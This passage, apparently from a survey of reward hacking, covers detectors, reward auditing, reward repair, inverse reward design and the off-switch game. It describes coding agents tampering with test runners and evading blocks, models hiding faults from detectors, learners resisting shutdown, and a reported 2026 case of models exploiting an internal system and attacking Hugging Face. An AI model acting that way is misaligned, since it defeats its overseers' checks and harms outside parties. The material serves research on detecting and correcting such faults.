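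Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict the typical onset of hacking for a model with 4 billion, with an average error of 11.3%. Predictions based on five real runs of the larger model had an error of 23.5%, because the onset varies a lot from one run to the next. How often a model hacked before training was a poor predictor of the onset, and some models with a higher initial rate took longer to reach it. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made hacking worse. By using the simulator to choose a better order, they nearly doubled the length of training before hacking took over.

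The simulator needs a detector for the loophole and examples of runs in which models exploited it. Nobody had a detector or examples for the car stopped on the ramp. A designer who had watched only the smaller networks would have had no reason to count stopped cars.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues proposed a way to detect bad policies that nobody predicted. The designer starts with a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable, though it is not the best possible. A detector must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic without access to the true reward. Their detectors run the unknown policy and regularly compare its choice of actions with the trusted policy's in the same situation, treating a large difference as a sign of a possible problem.

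The table shows the *AUROC* for three detectors. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger are two measures of how much the policies' choices differ. Each detector uses either the average difference over a run or the range from the smallest difference to the largest.

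| Task and fault in the proxy | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway merge, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Motorway merge, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Motorway merge, speed instead of journey time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Motorway bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic policy, political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

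Every detector did little better than guessing on at least one task. Picking the best detector for each task would give at least 71%, but a designer would have to know already which policies were bad. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, so the percentages are imprecise. One of the researchers decided which policies were problematic and left out the ambiguous ones, which made detection easier than it would be in practice.

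A more basic weakness is that the method measures how unusual a policy is, so it can also flag a policy that has found a better way to do the job. The pandemic results also suggest that the kind of difference matters. The harmful policies may have differed from the trusted one at only a few critical moments, which an average over the whole run would hide.

### Testing the evaluator

Designers can also look for weaknesses in the reward before a learner finds them. They change an answer in a way that has a known effect on its quality and check whether the score reflects that effect. *RubricRobustness* tests automatic graders by taking answers they have already scored and reversing the meaning of statements, removing parts or adding irrelevant text. If the score barely falls, a learner could get nearly the same score with a bad answer.

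*Reward Auditor* (2025) examines reward models in a similar way and corrects for the number of tests. Without this correction, a designer who runs 100 tests on a reward model with no faults, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect about five false alarms.

A 2026 version of the study by Shihab and colleagues uses such stress tests to detect reward hacking. It reports the same precision and recall for reinforcement learning as the earlier version, and 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall for language models. Stress tests cover only the weaknesses that someone thought of, and a learner, which may try millions of answers during training, can find others.

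### Finding the onset in training records

When a language model judge scores answers against a rubric, designers rarely know which of the judge's biases the model being trained will exploit, or when it will start. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a bias themselves. One judge scored each answer normally, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had some irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a fixed format, a blessing or praise for itself. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the sum of the two scores and tracked the normal score separately.

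The researchers tested four features on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight combinations, the total score kept rising while the normal score stalled or fell. In the other two, the model probably produced the feature too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it. The researchers dated the onset to the step where the bonus had visibly widened the gap between the two scores and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

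| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Agent's estimate | Fixed monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 | missed |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 | missed |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 | missed |

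The odds ratio shows whether the feature was more common in good answers (above 1) or in poor ones (below 1) during the first 60 steps. On both tasks, a higher ratio went with an earlier onset, probably because training makes every feature of a good answer more common, including irrelevant ones. The most urgent biases to find are therefore those that favour features good answers already tend to contain.

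The last two columns compare two detectors, neither of which could see the normal score. One is an AI agent that searches the training records. It compares early answers with late ones, hypothesizes what the learner is exploiting, counts how often that feature occurs, and estimates when the exploitation began. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. The other detector, a monitor that examines each step in isolation, missed half of the cases. A single self-praising answer may seem unremarkable, and the problem becomes clear only when such answers multiply. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

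Wang and colleagues also show how a benchmark that plays no part in training can still mislead by sharing the faults of the reward. The model that learned to praise itself on the instruction task scored 23.7 on a separate test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But it scored higher than the other model, 10.5 to 8.5, on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a language model as its judge. The researchers suspect that this judge gave higher scores for some of the same habits that the training reward favored.

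### Looking inside the reward model

A reward model may contain more information about an answer than its final score shows. Beigi, Jin and colleagues use this information to build a detector in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026). They train a language model, the Hacker, to earn high scores from a fixed reward model without being caught. They also train a classifier, the Auditor, to recognise the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates just before the score.

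The Auditor needs examples of exploits to learn from, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are good. The researchers therefore rate each one by comparing it with two other answers to the same request, one that people preferred and one that they rejected:

S = (1 − C) × G.

G is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected ones. C compares the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer in activation space with the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. It is 1 if the two directions match and lower if they differ. Suppose the rejected answer scores 0.4, the preferred one 0.6 and the Hacker's 0.9, so G is 1.5. If C is 0.9, S is only 0.15, and the Hacker's answer may simply be very good. If C is 0.2, S is 1.2, and the answer is probably an exploit.

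Beigi and colleagues tested the Auditor on 500 good answers and 500 exploits, all of which had high scores from the reward model. Those scores averaged 0.91 for the good answers and 0.89 for the exploits, too close to tell the two groups apart. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave the good answers an average rating of 0.78 and the exploits 0.34, while the Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. Depending on the kind of exploit, the Auditor wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of good answers and missed 5% to 9% of exploits.

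Other results from the same study are less impressive. The Auditor's average AUROC was 82%, which is lower than those error rates would allow on a single set of answers, so it must do worse on some sets than on others. Its ability to recognise unfamiliar exploits also varied. Auditors trained on either sycophancy or overlong answers detected the other fault fairly well, with an AUROC of 75% to 77%. Transfer between either of these faults and cheating on programming tests was weaker, with an AUROC of only 55% to 62%.

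The Auditor is also only partly independent, because it learns what a good answer is from answers people preferred. The researchers checked those answers against other measures of quality, but they acknowledge that faults in the preference data may need a different remedy. If people had consistently preferred flattering answers and nobody had checked those answers, the Auditor would have learned to accept flattery.

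### How much one alarm is worth

Detectors look most accurate on test sets in which reward hacking is common. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as detectors on about 5,000 records from public collections. The best had an AUROC of 96.2%. At the same alarm threshold, the models flagged between 2.2% and 35.3% of innocent records. The four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on records of agents using tools over many steps. Much AI coding work is now done this way.

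Alarms are also less reliable when the fault is rare. Suppose a company checks 10,000 sessions, and 2% of them contain a serious fault. Its detector catches 80% of the faulty sessions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That makes 160 correct alarms from the 200 faulty sessions and 490 false alarms from the other 9,800, so only about one in four alarms is correct.

These figures are realistic. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) found that, at a 5% false alarm rate, a small detector caught 83% of hacks and a language model judge caught 71%. Severe faults occurred in just under 2% of the real coding sessions that Rogero describes. If 21.3% of sessions were faulty, as in the episodes that Shihab and colleagues' experts labelled, about four in five of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

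The detector is still useful when most of its alarms are wrong. Reviewers could find most of the faults by reading 650 sessions instead of 10,000. Designers can also use the total number of alarms to tell whether faults are becoming more common. If the share of faulty sessions doubled to 4%, the detector would flag about 800 sessions instead of 650, a rise too large to be chance. Requiring a second detector with the same error rates to agree would make about 84% of alarms right, but the pair would catch only 64% of the faults. That calculation assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both are language models.

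All of this assumes the detector keeps catching 80% of faults. Deng and colleagues and Rogero both warn that training a model against a detector can teach it to hide faulty behaviour instead of stopping it. And if a model identifies a situation as a likely test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a strange habit to one of its rewards. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. No test score collapsed and no training measurement jumped. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when it checked the model's verbal habits after users complained about its oddly familiar manner. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words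 to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

Users and employees noticed many more mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4's responses. OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as frequent there as in other responses.

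OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. To find out whether this reward caused the mentions of goblins and gremlins, OpenAI compared answers that mentioned them with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward tended to score the answers that mentioned them higher. The shared task rules out a difference in subject matter as the explanation.

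The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but creatures such as goblins and gremlins also appeared in answers without it. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the personality during training and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy personality to other answers. Answers that models produce in training can also become examples for later training, and OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. That model had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it had the habit too. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered its training data.

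The investigation succeeded partly because the word "goblin" is easy to find. It is rare in ordinary answers, a simple search can count it, and it did little harm in the months before anyone explained it. GPT-4o's flattery was also visible in its answers. If the personality reward had instead favoured answers that sounded slightly more certain than the evidence justified, users might have liked them, and designers would have had no unusual word to search for. Comparing answers to the same task could still have revealed what the reward favoured, but only if someone had thought to check for certainty and had an independent measure of how certain each answer should have been.

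Much more serious behaviour can also go unnoticed if it happens where nobody is looking. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal software systems for more than two months in 2026. OpenAI found out in early July, when the system crashed.

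## Changing the reward after a fault is found

The simplest response to a fault is to block or penalise it. OpenAI did this in July 2026, after the crash revealed that its models had been exploiting an internal software system. According to Rogero, the company revoked the models' administrator access, fixed the vulnerabilities they had used and continued training. Days later, the models found another way to send each other messages through the same system. Soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks.

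### The next-best loophole

A penalty lowers the reward for one behaviour but doesn't fix whatever made it score well. Suppose that in the traffic simulation, stopping on the ramp earns a proxy reward of 15, creeping at walking pace earns 14 and merging normally earns 10. If the designer adds a penalty of 100 for stopping, the car will creep instead, and the drivers behind it will be hardly better off.

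Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, called this the problem of the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's article *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates it with an imaginary AI system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish, but when it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. Its programmers penalise that, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official list, and it looks for a new one. They penalise giving people drugs by force, and after a few more rounds it plans an advertising campaign for heroin. Each new plan differs from the last just enough to escape the penalty.

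In the story, the system behaves well for a while after the last penalty because it is not yet capable enough to find the next loophole. Good behaviour after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair will last.

The argument applies only when a learner searches for whatever scores well, its designers cannot specify exactly what they value, and the setting is too complicated for them to check every alternative. In noughts and crosses, a rule against playing in the centre works because there are only eight other squares and none of them is equivalent to the centre. Tax law is closer to meeting these conditions, since people who lose one loophole often find another that barely satisfies the wording of the new law.

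Designers now train coding agents on a test score and add penalties for known ways of cheating. This is fairly close to a design that Paul, a commenter on the article, dismissed, in which a system maximises an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions. He objected that nobody sensible would build such a system, because the design is hopeless for many other reasons. On his view, the article's argument counts against one kind of design and not against advanced AI in general.

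The problem also appeared in experiments by Williams and colleagues. After they filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, their chatbot stopped lying about flight bookings but began talking users out of travelling.

### Blocking shortcuts for coding agents

On a larger scale, the Qwen Team trains coding agents by having them repair faults in public software. Someone has usually published the real repair already, so an agent can pass the tests by finding it instead of working it out. To prevent this, the team deleted later changes from each project's history and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it. Rogero reports that when the team blocked certain actions on GitHub, which hosts much of this software, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

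*The Verification Horizon* examines what agents did after the team closed these routes. The table shows how often one model tried various shortcuts in training and how often those attempts passed the tests.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
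| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Agents still searched the project's history in a fifth of attempts, but these attempts succeeded slightly less often than average. Attempts in which the agent retrieved a copy of the solution succeeded more often than average, so training would tend to reinforce that behaviour. These figures do not prove that any shortcut caused success or failure, because agents may use some shortcuts mainly on hard tasks.

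The team then added a judge that removes tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests, and a monitor that checks every step an agent took to reach its answer. On three versions of SWE-Bench, a standard test of software repair, the rate of success through cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and honest success rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

If both rates are shares of all tasks, the total success rate fell from about 69% to 61%. A designer who looked only at the total would have concluded that the changes had made the agent worse, even though it was solving about 50% more tasks without cheating. The improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because if the team counted cheating with the same kind of monitor, any cheating the monitor missed would be counted as success without cheating.

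The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as a learner improves, so designers must keep improving the reward. Its results are consistent with this conclusion but cover too limited a range of ability to establish it.

### Learning a correction from comparisons

Designers often repair a reward by hand: they train a learner, watch what it does, edit the reward and train again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* automates this process. It keeps the designer's original reward and adds a correction:

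repaired reward = proxy reward + g.

Here g is a neural network that takes a situation, an action and its result, and outputs the amount to add to the reward. Its output starts at zero. In each round, the designer trains a policy on the current reward, people compare its behaviour with that of a *reference policy*, and the method refits g to all the comparisons so far. The reference policy might imitate a few human demonstrations, and it need not be very good.

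People compare two complete runs at a time, one from each policy. An earlier method showed them only runs of the policy trained on the flawed reward, and this method worked badly in the tomato garden. The garden has a sprinkler square that makes all the tomatoes look watered, so the best policy under the proxy goes there and stays. Because every run headed for the sprinkler, the reward model learned only that the tomatoes along the way were worth visiting, and the learner never explored the other half of the garden.

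When people prefer a run that the proxy scores lower, g could raise the preferred run's score or lower the other's. The method favours lowering, because in most known cases of reward hacking a bad behaviour gets too high a reward. It also discourages changes to runs in pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly. Both tendencies weaken as comparisons accumulate, so enough evidence can override them.

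The table shows how this might work in the traffic simulation, with invented numbers.

| What the cars do | True reward | Original proxy | Repaired proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the ramp | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Follow the reference policy | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Merge smoothly | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Merge and prevent jams further on | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The learner begins by blocking the ramp. In one comparison, people prefer the reference policy, so the correction lowers the reward for blocking from 10 to 4, and the next policy merges smoothly. If the correction had raised the reference policy's reward to 11, the learner would have copied that policy and never tried anything better. The paper constructs a similar case with many possible actions. With 100 actions, a method that compared random pairs would need 50 comparisons on average before one included the faulty action.

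The example also shows how the method can stop short of the best policy. People prefer smooth merging to the reference policy, and the repaired proxy also ranks it higher, so nothing triggers another correction. The learner never reaches the policy of preventing jams, which is better still.

The main guarantee is that if the best policy under the repaired reward is the same in two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, it is then not reward hacking relative to the reference policy. The policy is not guaranteed to ever stop changing. The guarantee also assumes that people choose without error, that the comparisons cover everything either policy might do, and that people judge each run by how far its actions fall short of the best possible ones. The paper acknowledges that people may not judge complete runs this way.

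A second theorem limits the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds to an amount that grows roughly with √T. With four times as many rounds, the limit on the average shortfall per round would roughly halve. However, the theorem covers a version of the method that explores more widely than the simpler one used in the main experiments, and it requires the true return to be a weighted sum of known features.

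The number of comparisons the method saves depends on the task. For the traffic and tomato tasks, each round compared each of 19 runs of one policy with each of 19 runs of the other, for a total of 361 comparisons. Glucose control used 1,521 per round and pandemic policy used 6,241. After two rounds, the method did substantially better than every alternative on all the tasks except traffic, where it matched RLHF that learned a reward from scratch. Two rounds of the tomato task took 722 comparisons, while a reward model learned from scratch still led the learner to stay in a single tomato square after 1,800.

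All these comparisons came from a simulated evaluator with access to the true reward, because paying experts for so many would have cost too much. Real evaluators would find some of them very hard. Even after the researchers cut each 5,760-step run of glucose control into thirds, someone would have to compare two records of 1,920 steps each. In the tomato garden, the results got worse when the researchers doubled the noise in the evaluator's choices, so that it judged a pair correctly 75% of the time instead of 90%. Real evaluators might also prefer the policy that blocked the ramp if they could not see the cars waiting on it.

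The method worked about as well with an untrained reference policy that behaved at random. That is convenient, but the main guarantee is then only that the method does at least as well as random behaviour, which is nearly worthless. The original proxy matters more than the reference policy. When the researchers replaced the proxy with a random reward in the tomato garden, the method failed to find a near-optimal policy, so it suits designers whose reward is mostly right.

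A repaired reward can also lead to over-optimisation. The researchers trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. Performance held steady or improved for traffic and pandemic policy, but for glucose control it eventually declined. They also restarted the policy in every round, usually from the reference policy. If a designer continued training the old policy instead, it might retain behaviour learned from the old reward.

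### Asking about imagined behaviour

With this repair method, people see a fault only after a learner has adopted it. An earlier paper, *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), tried to expose faults before deployment. Its system first explores at random and learns to predict what each action will lead to. It then uses these predictions to generate imaginary runs, and the user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.

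The system generates four kinds of run:

- runs about which several copies of the reward model disagree
- runs that the reward model scores very highly
- runs that it scores very low
- runs unlike any that the user has already labelled.

The high-scoring runs are the most direct test for reward hacking because they show what a learner would do if it optimised the current reward model. If the user labels one of these runs as bad, the designers can correct the reward model before any learner acts on it.

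In one test, a learner had to reach a goal region while avoiding a trap. During training it started in the corner near the goal, so its real behaviour rarely took it to the trap. Methods that collected feedback only on real behaviour therefore did not learn that the trap was unsafe, and their reward models wrongly extrapolated that continuing past the goal towards it was good. The researchers then moved the start to the opposite corner, where learners trained with these methods fell into the trap 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues' system had collected feedback on imaginary visits to the trap. Its reward model identified every unsafe position, and its learner never entered one.

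The users in these experiments were also simulated, and the tasks were simple: navigation, a racing game and recognising handwritten digits. The random exploration may also enter unsafe states, although designers can reuse what the system learns from it for many later tasks. How realistic the imaginary runs should be depended on the task. For navigation, the system had to imagine positions that the learner could not have reached in training, but in the racing game it did best when it kept to runs consistent with its predictions. An exploit that depends on something the predictions leave out would not appear in any imaginary run.

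Designers of coding agents now use another method to find faults in advance. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model of that name, describes a "hack agent" that looks for ways to cheat in the training environments before the learner uses them. The hack agent found many exploits that the developers had not seen in training and that their existing precautions did not cover. The developers blocked these exploits and ran the hack agent again, repeating the process until it found no successful exploit in any environment. This is a stronger test than waiting for the learner to cheat, but it covers only exploits that the hack agent can find, and a learner that becomes more capable during training may find others.

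### Updating the proxy as conditions change

A proxy may need to change even if nobody made a mistake in choosing it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender, optimising revenue and engagement helped at first but later did harm. Their paper also describes how a designer could prevent this by updating the proxy.

The *sensitivity* of an attribute is the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the extra resources used. In the recommender, each attribute adds its value to utility and the square of its value to resource use. The sensitivity of an attribute with value s is therefore 1/(2s), so scarce attributes have high sensitivity. The table gives the sensitivities at three points along the learner's path.

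| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Utility | Sensitivity of revenue and engagement | Sensitivity of diversity and well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 16 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

At the start, a unit of resources does about seven times as much good in revenue as in diversity, so revenue plus engagement is a good proxy. At (5, 5, 5, 5), a unit does equal good in all four, so the designer should stop the learner. If the learner has already reached (7, 7, 1, 1), the designer should switch the proxy to diversity plus well-being, which would lead it back toward (5, 5, 5, 5).

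Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any small change that raises the proxy also raises utility. The designer can accumulate these small improvements by updating the proxy often enough. The guarantee ends when the most sensitive attribute outside the proxy is as sensitive as those inside it.

The result requires an *efficient* learner, one that lowers an omitted attribute only as far as needed to raise the proxy. An inefficient learner could destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. The designer's only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately, which yields no benefit.

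The learner must also change the world slowly compared with how often people review it. If the recommender's designer had looked only at the start and at (7, 7, 1, 1), they would have missed the whole gain from 16 to 20 and its later loss. Finally, the designer must be able to see the current state and still change the proxy or stop the learner. OpenAI could do neither while its models were exploiting the internal system unnoticed.

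This last condition is demanding because the designers need some idea of well-being's sensitivity to know when to update, and they left well-being out of the proxy because it is extremely hard to measure. But they need only a rough judgement of which attributes now matter most for the resources they use. An occasional survey might provide that, even though it would be too slow and expensive to serve as a training reward.

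Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the designer can reach the best state with an efficient learner that leaves every attribute outside the proxy unchanged. In this method, each proxy pairs the most sensitive attributes with the least sensitive. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), the designer could ask for revenue plus diversity while engagement and well-being stay the same. The learner would move to (5, 1, 5, 7), for a utility of 18. A second round with engagement and well-being would bring it to (5, 5, 5, 5). Keeping the other attributes unchanged would be hard on a real platform, because the designer may not know everything that has to stay fixed.

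### Whether repair can keep up

Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a particular fault once they have identified it, but object that there are too many possible faults to list and exclude in advance. In their electricity grid example, a rule against loosening the safety limits would not stop the system from altering the simulator.

Marklund and colleagues' bound on the information in a safe reward applies only to a reward fixed in advance. A designer who keeps updating the reward does not need a complete list of outcomes, because they can ignore those that never become possible and correct only what the learner does or is about to do. In the repair experiments, which worked this way, a few rounds of comparisons fixed most of the damage.

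The number of repairs a reward needs depends on how much each one covers. If penalising heroin also taught the system to avoid cocaine and every other drug, the designers in Arbital's story would have needed only one penalty. Arbital argues that we should not expect this, because a simple phrase such as "low-value" summarises a very complicated set of human judgements that a few examples will not convey. The evidence is mixed. The Qwen Team's monitor covered enough kinds of cheating to nearly eliminate the cheating it could recognise, but OpenAI's fixes to its internal system lasted only days.

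Repair also assumes that people can still correct each fault after it occurs. Suppose every new exploit has a 2% chance of causing irreversible harm. After 50 exploits, the chance of at least one such harm is about 64%, even if the designers repair every fault promptly. Irreversible harm is a minor concern for a chatbot that mentions goblins too often, but a serious one for a system that runs an electricity grid.

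Arbital recommends limiting such a system to strategies that people have approved, instead of allowing everything except known faults. This would rule out unforeseen exploits from the start, but also unforeseen improvements. Keeping a learner close to its base policy has the same drawback.

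## Learners designed to doubt their reward

A learner that optimizes a fixed proxy treats the current version as final, even if the designer updates it often. Some researchers have proposed learners that instead treat the reward they receive as evidence about the true reward. Such a learner can be cautious when it has little evidence, and it may have a reason to accept correction.

### A stated reward as evidence

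*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that designers write rewards with particular situations in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets, and it works well. But the reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that simply maximises the reward will drive straight through any lava it later encounters.

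*Inverse reward design* means working backwards from the designer's proxy to what she probably wanted. It assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(proxy given true reward) ∝ exp(β × G).

Here G is the true return of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, β reflects the designer's skill, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate true reward.

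Suppose the shortest path on the training map crosses grass, and a detour worth 9 avoids it. The short path is worth 10 if grass is harmless and 7 if it is bad. The engineer can choose a proxy that penalises grass or one that ignores it. With β at 1, she would penalise grass with probability 0.88 if it is bad and 0.27 if it is harmless. If the learner initially assigned a 50% probability to grass being bad, seeing the penalty would raise that to 77%.

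By the same calculation, the proxy's missing penalty for lava is no evidence about whether lava is harmful. The training map has no lava, so the engineer would have been equally likely to choose this proxy whatever she thought of lava.

The full calculation takes a lot of computing power because the learner has to evaluate every other proxy the designer could have chosen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by either sampling some of the alternatives or treating the proxy as a set of demonstrations of good behaviour on the training map.

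### From doubt to caution

A learner that doubts its reward does not become cautious if it maximises the average of the possible rewards. Suppose that on a new map the direct route crosses one square of lava and is otherwise worth 16, while a detour is worth 12. The learner considers lava equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, so the direct route is worth 6, 16 or 26. The average is 16, which is more than 12, so the learner drives through the lava, just as it would if it were certain that lava was worth 0.

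Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the learner plan for the worst case. The direct route is worth 6 at worst and the detour 12, so the learner takes the detour. In their simulations, this reliably avoided lava when the robot could tell terrain types apart. It also helped when the designer had no lava detector and fitted the reward to raw measurements. It worked less well when software first labelled each square as dirt, grass or a target and the proxy scored those labels. The learner then had to find a reward on the raw measurements that explained behaviour planned from the labels, and estimate how uncertain that reward was.

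The method also reduced a simple form of reward hacking. Two sensors agreed on every training map, but on the test maps one classified lava as a target and the other classified it as grass. The cautious learner could not tell from the proxy which sensor the designer would have trusted, so it went to a target that both sensors identified as one.

A learner that plans for the worst also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The method works only if the candidate rewards include something close to the true one. If the robot perceives terrain only as colour values and every candidate is a weighted sum of those values, there may be no candidate that describes what the engineer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that designers' errors follow a simple random pattern, although real designers may repeat the same mistake.

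Designers can reduce the learner's doubt by providing more evidence. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines these into one estimate of the true reward. A reward written for a map with lava would resolve the uncertainty about lava that the first map left, but only if a designer thought to include lava.

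### The off-switch game

A learner that is unsure of its reward may also have a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is good for the person, but it is unsure whether the action is good.

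Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who always judges rightly | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Defer to a person who errs 30% of the time | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.18 |

Deferring is best because the person's decision contains information that the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who always judges correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is at all unsure whether the action is good or bad. If the off switch were triggered at random, say by lightning, the shutdown would carry no information and the robot would have no reason to leave the switch working.

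With the numbers in the table, deferring is worthwhile if the person errs less than about 43% of the time. The paper assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which makes deferring more attractive. If the person blocked the good action 27% of the time but allowed the bad one only 12% of the time, deferring would yield 0.34.

A robot that is certain the action is worth +1 has no reason to defer. It gets 1 by acting or by deferring to a perfect judge, but only 0.7 by deferring to someone who errs 30% of the time. A robot that is 95% sure gets 0.85 on average by acting, so deferring is better only if the person errs less than about 9.5% of the time. Sometimes a system should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

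A learner made as uncertain as possible could not choose a useful action to propose, so designers cannot solve the problem that way. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the person's decision is the only source of information. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

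### Errors outside the learner's doubt

The off-switch result assumes that the learner's doubts are the right ones. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens if they are not. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game, and an incorrigible system is one that resists correction.)

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. Only the person knows which value the risky action has. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that causes the learner to score the −50 outcome as +54. A learner with this error takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. The error therefore leads to the −50 outcome in 5% of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The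 other 95% of cases can contribute at most 1.9, since no outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the person does.

An off switch that the learner can choose to ignore does not help, because a learner with the error expects no gain from obeying. If the programmers instead hard-code shutdown, the person can order the safe action and shut the learner down if it disobeys. This yields 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the learner can find a route on which the switch doesn't work, it will take that route and the expected loss returns. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correct learner shut down, so it achieves nothing. Compensating the learner for the reward it loses by shutting down works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces its reward, but not if avoiding the switch slightly increases it.

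The theorems about deferring do not apply here because they assume the learner correctly infers the person's values from the evidence. Carey argues that a safe learner would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far too much to compute. It would be better for shutdown to depend on a weaker assumption, such as the correctness of one small, verified piece of code.

*Human Control* (2023) later proved that a learner of this kind does respect shutdown under certain conditions, including that the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the learner knows what the person has observed. This narrows the disagreement, but the conditions are demanding, since people may want to stop a system because of something it has not seen.

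*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that infers people's preferences from their orders. Because people sometimes give mistaken orders, a learner with a correct model can do better than one that always obeys. But if the model leaves out something people care about, the learner may do worse. Suppose a self-driving car's model allows only two preferences, that faster is always better or that slower is always better. Neither preference would explain an order to drive at medium speed, so the car would never obey it.

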